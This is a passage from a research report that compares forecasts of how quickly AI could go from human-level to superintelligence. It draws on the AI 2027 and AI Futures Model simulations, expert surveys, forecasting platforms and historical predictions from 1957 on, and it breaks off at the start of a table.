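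The simulated median for the whole takeoff is somewhat longer, about 13 months, because some runs take extremely long. The 80% interval for human-only time on the last step is 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the arrival of ASI is June 2027 to after 2100. Because of these long tails, the median dates of the last two milestones are five months apart, but the median time between them is only two months.

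### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superhuman coders make programming about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up much less, since experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what to try. They estimated that concentrating computing power on the most valuable project might speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times, and running smaller experiments by 1.2 to 2 times. They also included gains from less waste and more sophisticated experiments, and a reduction because copies of the same AI share blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave an overall speedup of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5.

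The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and relied instead on two estimates from small surveys, 26 and 24. One survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies what would happen if everyone had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace.

The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

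The 19 years for the second step come from a calculation about diminishing returns. Suppose it takes 10 years of research to automate the median researcher and another 5 to match the best one. Total research has then grown by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The second step is twice as large as the one from median to best, so the total has to grow by that factor twice more, to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years, which is about 19 more years.

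If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the total would have doubled, and the next step would need 60 years instead of 19. With the same speed-ups, that step would take about eleven calendar months instead of under four. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for AI to go from matching an average researcher to matching an excellent one, which nobody has measured.

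### Criticisms and replies

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critical essay on *AI 2027*, describes the project as the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise. Publishing the assumptions also made them easier to criticize. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for estimates. Their medians were 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the project's forecast. They expected the second step to take fewer years of human-only work, 11.5 instead of 19, so their longer calendar time implies that they expected AI to speed up research much less.

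Some critics object that, by Amdahl's law, the tasks AI can't speed up would hold back research as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments, so that the same amount of slow work produces more progress. This reply is good as long as AI's judgement keeps improving far beyond the human range. They think choosing better experiments could bring at least a thousandfold gain, but their evidence is mostly the large differences between human researchers.

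Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that r is probably close to or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data. A software explosion would then improve AI's efficiency less than tenfold before fading. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an r of about 4. They argue that the usual estimates measure how much less compute it takes to reach an old level of ability, and so miss the value of abilities that older methods could never reach. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. They concede that such gains are hard to measure, so their argument, though reasonable, does not establish an r as high as 4.

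Critics also objected to the mathematics of the companion model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, in many runs along a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. This is true whether the horizon starts at one minute or one day, so the shape of the curve can affect the forecast more than the data do.

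In defence, Lifland argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. On AXRP he acknowledged that the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and that people disagree wildly about how capable a superhuman coder must be. The original model gave exponential and superexponential growth a weight of 45% each. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model in response to feedback, which made his forecast noticeably but not much later.

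### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's median inputs, the simulation puts the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031. The older model's superexponential curve had put that milestone in January 2027.

AI speeds up research less before the milestone in the new model, which accounts for about two of the five additional years. The old model left out diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research productivity would have doubled the rate of progress forever. It also contained a programming error that exaggerated how useful AI would be before the milestone. Slower growth in computing and staff adds about a year, and the computing that experiments need adds about another. Changes to other inputs, mostly for the time horizon, add the fifth. The project says these improvements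 to the model changed its views more than new data did.

The new model uses these main milestones:

- An automated coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
- A superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
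- ASI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is close to the strictest single-human level, which requires matching the best person at each task, but it excludes physical work. A more concrete test is whether it could fully automate 95% of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely, after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. It only has to be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

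In the simulation, the speed of AI research depends on human staff, AI labour, computing power for experiments and "research taste" (the ability to choose good directions and learn from results). This research improves software. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, which then improves both coding and taste. The model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than its date for the automated coder.

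The first version, with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The model's takeoff results vary widely. In some runs, the superhuman AI researcher leads to ASI within months, while in others the acceleration fades and companies need much more computing power to continue. The table gives the chances for the whole period from automated coder to ASI, as of December 2025. The last column includes Lifland's adjustments for things the model leaves out.

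| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| 3 years or more, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model projects because the model doesn't account for how AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He expects these effects to matter most if software alone does not cause an intelligence explosion.

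The step from TED-AI to ASI falls within this period, and so cannot take longer than it, because an AI that matches the best experts at virtually everything should also be able to replace a coding staff. Lifland's figures therefore imply that, if both milestones arrive, there is at least a 60% chance that ASI follows TED-AI within three years and at least a 30% chance that it follows within one.

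The speed at which AI's research taste improves probably affects takeoff more than any other input. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between its two takeoff models to this input. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took roughly 70% as long as the one before. With the new median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved.

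Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Six doublings, a 64-fold gain, would take about nine months with the old ratio and two and a half years with the new one. Growth in computing power, which the model includes and the 2025 forecast did not, would shorten both times. This helps explain why a fast takeoff remains fairly likely even though the median case has no explosion from taste alone.

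The authors estimated this input from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures, which is at best indirect evidence. In 38% of the runs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling faster than the last. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo called the AI Futures Model the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but trusted its takeoff speeds less than its dates for the automated coder. In December 2025 he expected little new evidence on takeoff within a year.

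The takeoff also tends to be short when the first milestone comes early. Lifland argued on AXRP that if AI automates coding soon, progress must have needed relatively little computing and research, so the later steps will probably need relatively little too. In the runs where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share with faster acceleration than *AI 2027* rises from about 17% to 35%. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right. He thinks a late start could lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would by then have accumulated vast amounts of computing power.

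### The updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the median for the automated coder to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half. The time horizon had been growing faster than they expected, and they shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

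Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. Part of the shift therefore comes from his lower requirement rather than from faster progress.

In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead trust "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, more than time horizons. Their preferred method extrapolates this uplift, and a simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about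 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

The date is only as reliable as these three numbers. Based on a METR study of programmers, Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for the present uplift. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months and a date in 2030. Starting from 2 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it gives late 2027.

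Kokotajlo got almost the same date from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue as he did from the uplift method, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is modest evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself. The authors tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

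The August version also slows takeoff by including the time needed to train a new system with the improved software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third author, further corrected for delays that the model may have missed. In a quarter of his runs, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and TED-AI. He also capped the length of many runs at between two and ten years, to allow for AI speeding up chip production.

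Overall, the forecasts became slightly earlier. A reader remarked that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, before early 2029. Lifland called it somewhat concerning that his own median had not moved closer to Kokotajlo's as the dates approached. The authors said their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so laws or voluntary pauses that slow it down would make the actual dates later.

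### What this means for all of humanity

These simulations compare ASI with the best individual humans. An estimate of AI labour helps show how far apart the dates for reaching that level and matching all of humanity might be. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to have the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in 2027, and calculated that 5% of this computing power could run the equivalent of 50,000 superhuman AI researchers at 30 times human speed. That is equivalent to 1.5 million humans, or 30 million if the company used all its chips.

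Eight billion is about 270 times as many. Closing that gap would take 2.4 years at tenfold growth a year, or four years at fourfold growth. But in the forecast, ASI arrives only about nine months after the superhuman AI researcher, so by this measure it could come well before AI supplies as much labour as humanity. Other companies' chips would shorten the wait for that much labour, and so would a software explosion if developers used its gains to run more copies. Developers might prefer to use those gains for smarter systems, which would bring ASI sooner without adding as many workers.

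The forecast's 2,000-fold speed-up for ASI compares AI with one company's human staff working on software, not with all the world's scientists, engineers and other workers, so it does not settle the matter either.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of the text of *AI 2027*, uses a definition closer to the all-humanity level in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He asks how long it will take to get from AGI to an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. That is about 100 times civilisation's normal pace, so the AI should pass the all-humanity level in research and development before reaching it. Unlike the simulations' ASI, it would also have to overcome the delays of building and testing things in the physical world.

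## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms say

The simulations depend on inputs that a handful of modellers chose. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect the views of hundreds or thousands of people, and some have asked how long AI will take to go from human level to far beyond it. The answers usually imply a decade or more, whereas in many simulation runs it takes months or a few years. The questions compare AI with individual people or with people in their occupations, or ask how fast technology will advance, but none compares AI with all of humanity together.

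### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to the median-person bar. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival.

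The first group in the table had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI in 2011. Most were theorists, often critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second group had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI in 2012 and mostly did technical work towards AGI. The third consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth consisted of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

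| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Far beyond every human within 2 years | Within 30 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 24 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 15 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 27 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 30 |
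| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 19 |

The last column is an illustrative calculation that assumes the probability rises in a straight line between 2 and 30 years. If each doubling of the time adds the same probability instead, the figure for all respondents falls from 19 years to 11. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask about 5 or 10 years, so we can't tell which assumption is closer to the respondents' views.

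The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on participants in the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the replies. The other three groups had medians between 50% and 60%. Opinions also varied widely within the groups. The mean answer for two years was 19%, almost twice the median, because a minority thought a very short gap quite likely.

People who consider the subject misguided may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused because he thought the questionnaire was biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, and three did. Two of the three were among the most-cited authors, and they expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. This gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three people are far too few to settle the question. Müller and Bostrom stress that they wanted to find out what experts think, not to produce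 well-founded predictions.

In a smaller survey from 2009, 21 participants at an AGI conference expected AI to pass a nine-year-old's school exams in 2030, pass as human in conversation in 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize in 2045. They thus expected AI to take 15 years to go from the level of a child's schoolwork to that of the best individual scientists.

### The AI Impacts surveys

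AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the largest series of surveys on the subject, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third, which had 2,778 respondents.

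These surveys define HLMI more demandingly than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some are also asked what will happen within 2 and 30 years of HLMI, including whether AI will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" and whether machine intelligence will dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example tenfold.

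| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| AI vastly better within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

By the same arithmetic, the 2023 answers imply an even chance of vastly better AI about 17 to 24 years after HLMI, and of much faster technological progress about 8 to 16 years after it.

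The progress question comes closest to the all-humanity level, at least for research. If machine intelligence makes technology advance ten times as fast as it otherwise would, machines add nine times as much progress as humanity would have made alone, so they would have passed humanity's combined contribution earlier. Respondents also thought such a speedup more likely than AI that is vastly better at every profession, which makes sense if many expert-level systems would be enough to cause it. But the question is about the speed of technology, and respondents may have been thinking more about new products reaching the market than about who does the research.

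AI Impacts also asked how likely it is that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, in a version where the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent in all three surveys gave roughly even odds. This is hard to reconcile with a chance of much faster progress that rises in a straight line from 20% after two years to 80% after thirty, which would be only about 26% after five. It fits better if much of the probability lies in the first few years. However, the argument is only that the feedback "could" have this effect, so someone might accept it and still expect slower progress.

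The answers about the gap barely changed from 2016 to 2023, although the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years closer. Respondents may have good reason to think that the date of HLMI is a poor guide to what follows. It is also possible that few of them have a worked-out view of the period after HLMI, and that 10%, 20% and 80% simply express "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "likely" as numbers.

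### A date that keeps moving

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median date for HLMI moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. If the forecast had stayed at 2061, the wait would have fallen only to 37 years.

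Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI 13 years earlier than respondents in 2022 had. Their dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved by an average of only one year. If respondents had become more impressed by AI in general, they would probably have moved both. Grace and colleagues found that widening the pool of respondents from two publication venues to six had no notable effect on the answers.

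Large shifts in the same direction suggest that earlier respondents gave too little weight to what they could already see, although the new systems may have surprised them. Either way, the date forecast in a single survey is a poor guide to when AI will match any single human, because the next survey can move it by more than a decade.

### All tasks or all occupations

In the 2023 survey, the estimated dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A different set of respondents gave the second date, estimating when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey published in 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, so the difference had shrunk from 69 years to 56.

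An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. Grace and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't know what causes it. They suggest several possible explanations:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption.
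- Respondents who got the occupations question first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
- Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Others may have given the date when employers would actually adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

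Sarma and colleagues also read the occupations date that way, which shows how easily this happens. Physical work seems a weaker explanation. In 2016, respondents to the survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues expected AI to be able to work as a surgeon by 2053, eight years before they expected it to be able to do every task. In 2023, respondents most often named occupations in computing or mathematics as among the last to be automated, followed by science and then healthcare.

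The wording of the question also changes the forecast wait by a factor of two. In 2023, half of the respondents received a probability and gave a year, and the other half received a year and gave a probability. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second, made up of similar people, put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

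The 69 years between the "every task" and "every occupation" dates are not a reliable estimate of the gap between the single-human level and the economic reading of the all-humanity level. Most or all of that difference could be an effect of wording. The "every occupation" definition also covers only what machines can do, so a single prototype for each occupation would meet it while adding almost nothing to world output. People's answers differ by decades between "task" and "occupation", which are familiar words, so their dates for matching "all of humanity" would probably depend even more on how the phrase was explained.

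Both series of surveys ask each respondent directly about the time after HLMI. This is safer than subtracting one group's median from another's, and respondents don't have to date two distant events. But no survey has tested how much different wordings would change these answers.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI more precisely than the other surveys do, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in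 that job. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

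Without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, the experts' figures imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Interpolating between those figures puts the overall median around 2057 or 2058.

The panel also had to predict its own verdict, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. A respondent who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date than the one they expect for AGI itself. Forecasts of this kind are easy to misreport. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post presenting the panel, welcomed the institute's correction of an earlier result. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality, not that the scenario had a 23% chance of happening.

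Even so, the panel's date is surprisingly late. HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys covers every task, including physical work, but those respondents expected it by 2042, eight years before the panel expects a machine that only has to do office work. The panel also answered more than a year later, after much further progress. Its easier definition should have led to an earlier date, so the difference in definitions evidently can't explain the two groups' disagreement.

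The panel's experts also gave 2030 as the median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Their median date for AGI is about 20 years later. The AI Futures Project expects this gap to be only a few years, so the two groups' forecasts diverge well before AI matches any single human.

Another of the panel's questions gives an indirect upper estimate for the all-humanity level. The American statistician Nate Silver devised a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that AI will reach level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. If AI matched everything humanity can do and people made full use of it, it would be hard to rank below level 10. However, AI could have that ability for some years before it changed society this much.

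### Metaculus and other forecasts

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts and updates the result as they revise them. It has separate questions on the arrival of a "weakly general" AI and of the first general AI system, which has to pass harder tests. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed median forecasts of 23 August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900.

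*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that in 2020 the median forecast for the first general AI system was 2062. That date moved about 30 years earlier in six years, a larger shift than in the AI Impacts surveys. Sarma and colleagues point out that such forecasts have moved earlier even for questions that require skill in robotics.

The two Metaculus dates, four years apart, are for an easier and a harder version of roughly the single-human level, so the difference between them does not measure the gap between matching one human and matching all of humanity. Platforms that update continuously avoid one weakness of surveys, whose answers can be old by the time anyone reads them. The latest AI Impacts data, for example, were more than 18 months old at publication.

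The forecasting group Sentinel gives a median date of 2039 for ASI, with a range from 2028 to 2050. It defines ASI as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and it assumes no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. Its median is 11 years before the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AGI, so combining the two forecasts to estimate the time from AGI to ASI would give a negative number.

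In October 2026, the news publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI and ASI, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. AGI meant AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and ASI meant AI that considerably exceeds the best experts in a wide range of fields. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 6% thought ASI already existed, while 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25.

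For most respondents who think AGI is already here, the gap between the two milestones has begun. But the totals for each question don't show how far apart any one respondent's two dates are. About 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since about 66% said AGI existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% held both views. These people expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

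### Who answers, and how carefully

Müller and Bostrom got replies from about 31% of the people they invited. AI Impacts got replies from 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when it analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Grace writes in *FAQ*, a post defending the methods, that low rates are normal for surveys this large. The invitations did not mention risk, AI Impacts paid respondents, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. People who did their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

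The shortage of respondents from leading AI companies may be a bigger problem. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think these researchers are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less at the conferences used to draw the sample. These researchers also see new systems first. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. If that difference holds more widely, the big surveys lean towards long gaps. However, company staff have personal reasons to believe in fast progress, including the value of their shares and the careers they have chosen.

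Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast are different skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* observes that good forecasters have mostly proved their skill on near-term current events, and it may not carry over to distant, unprecedented ones. People with shorter timelines also don't seem to make better short-term forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

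How much thought goes into an answer may matter as much as who gives it. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, and only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents probably spend a minute at most on a question about what will happen 30 years after an event that has not yet occurred.

Some of the answers are inconsistent. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving famous open problems in mathematics within 27 years, but a 50% chance of being able to do every task (HLMI) within 24. They also expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, five years before HLMI. If so, AI would have been doing a large part of AI research for years by the time HLMI arrived, and any acceleration should have been well under way. Yet the median respondent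 gave only a 20% chance of much faster technological progress within two years after HLMI. Averaging many answers can cancel random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

### Why these gaps are longer than the simulated ones

Lifland gave a 60% chance that ASI would follow the automated coder within three years. The median AI Impacts respondent gave a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years of HLMI, although HLMI is a much later starting point than automated coding. Part of the difference comes from the end point, because the survey's "all professions" includes plumbers and nurses. AI would need excellent robots and software to be vastly better at their work, whereas the AI Futures Project's ASI only has to do cognitive tasks.

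The simulations also include the feedback from AI to AI research, but survey respondents can ignore it, and someone who extrapolates from the pace of research during their own career will forecast decades. When forecasters have to consider the feedback, their estimates can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. For scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%.

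The median gap can also be long when respondents see a substantial chance of a short one. If they think the explosion argument has a 45% chance of being right, and expect a gap of two years if it is right and 30 years if it is wrong, their median gap is 30 years. Raising the 45% to 55% would reduce the median to two years. Respondents put the argument close to even odds in every AI Impacts survey, so a median of 10 or 20 years may describe hardly any of the futures they consider likely.

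## Individual predictions from 1957 to 2026 and how they turned out

Most survey answers are anonymous, but well-known researchers, executives and writers have predicted dates for advanced AI under their own names since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Most of these were for when AI would match or surpass a person, so they test forecasts of the single-human level. No forecast of the gap between matching one person and matching all of humanity can be tested yet, because the gap only starts once AI reaches the single-human level.

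### Predictions that have come due

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects failed forecasts with their wording. The table paraphrases seven of the best known.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | The computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
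| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | No machine could |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will more probably than not exist before the end of the century | 2000 | Nobody built one |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | 1978 | No machine did |
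| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities by around 2010 | 2010 | The hardware arrived, the abilities did not |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Within thirty years, people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Nobody had created it |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001 | AI that improves itself will take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2020 | It did not |

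A website that collects only failed predictions can't show what share of all predictions failed. This one leaves out, for example, Ray Kurzweil's correct 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000. It also contains mistakes, such as listing a 1999 prediction by Kurzweil that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019, when his book gave the date as 2029.

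Simon and Newell, two founders of AI research, made their chess prediction in a speech in November 1957 and published it the next year. The prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. Deep Blue could only play chess, so people who took world-class chess as a sign of general intelligence would also have been wrong. Simon's 1965 prediction comes closest to this report's definition of the single-human level, and it is now more than forty years overdue.

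Good's prediction is harder to score because he said only that the machine was more likely than not to appear by 2000. Someone who gives events a 55% chance should expect 45% of them not to happen, so one failure counts much less against Good than against Simon, who sounded certain.

The Minsky quotation comes from an article in *Life* magazine, which Minsky later said had misquoted him. In the article, he also predicts that the machine will reach genius level within a few months, and that a few months later its powers will be incalculable. If he did say this, it was one of the earliest forecasts of a very short gap.

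Moravec, a roboticist, made his forecast by estimating how much computing the brain does and extending the trend in computer speed until it reached that level. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) puts the brain at 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second and describes the belief that a single computer would match this within 20 to 30 years, with software following soon after. A leading AI chip now performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the hardware arrived early. But matching the brain also requires the right software, which took much longer to develop than Moravec expected.

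This failure weakens forecasts of when AI will match a single human more than forecasts of how long it will then take to match all of humanity. The argument from computing power takes human-level software as given and depends largely on hardware growth, which Moravec predicted roughly correctly.

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end "shortly after" such an intelligence arrived. Hutter quotes the thirty-year prediction, and the website counts it as false. But the thirty-year deadline was for the means to create such an intelligence, not for its arrival, and it is debatable whether the methods of 2023 qualify. In the same essay, Vinge gave a more definite range, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period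 has not ended, and neither has the one in a 1998 paper by Bostrom, which argued for superhuman AI in the first third of this century.

Forecasts of a short gap are almost as old as the field. Minsky predicted a few months, and Vinge predicted "shortly after". Hutter also quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version of Solomonoff's endless doublings, in which the whole series would finish within four years of machines reaching human equivalence. Yudkowsky was wrong about when this would start, but that is little evidence about how long it would take.

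The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, a website, judges some forecasts by criteria the forecasters didn't set. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. The archive counts this as false because the number of American radiologists has grown. That growth shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't measure whether software reads scans better than people do. The archive also lists a 2016 statement by Mark Zuckerberg, but he described better-than-human vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years as one of his company's goals, so it is not clearly a prediction.

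### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Famous failures are a poor sample of AI predictions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a more systematic study, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They collected 257 published statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these dates to a single year and compared it with the year the prediction was made.

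More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that had already failed had a similar spread to those still open. This suggests that people predict a similar wait whatever the state of the technology, perhaps because twenty years is soon enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to rule out. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying of old age.

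Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. In 2016 AI Impacts traced this result to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column as marking who was an expert, when it recorded the type of reasoning behind each prediction. They agreed that this was a mistake. In AI Impacts' edited version of the dataset, people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. In the few predictions made before 1980, the predicted date was also fewer years away than in later ones.

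The clustering does not depend on that column. However, the dataset includes only people who published a date, and people who expect AI in the distant future have less reason to write about it. The study also could not determine which group was more accurate, because no predicted date for human-level AI had come true by 2012.

### People who date both milestones

Few people give a date for each milestone. The table lists the best-known examples, with the year of each statement.

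| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
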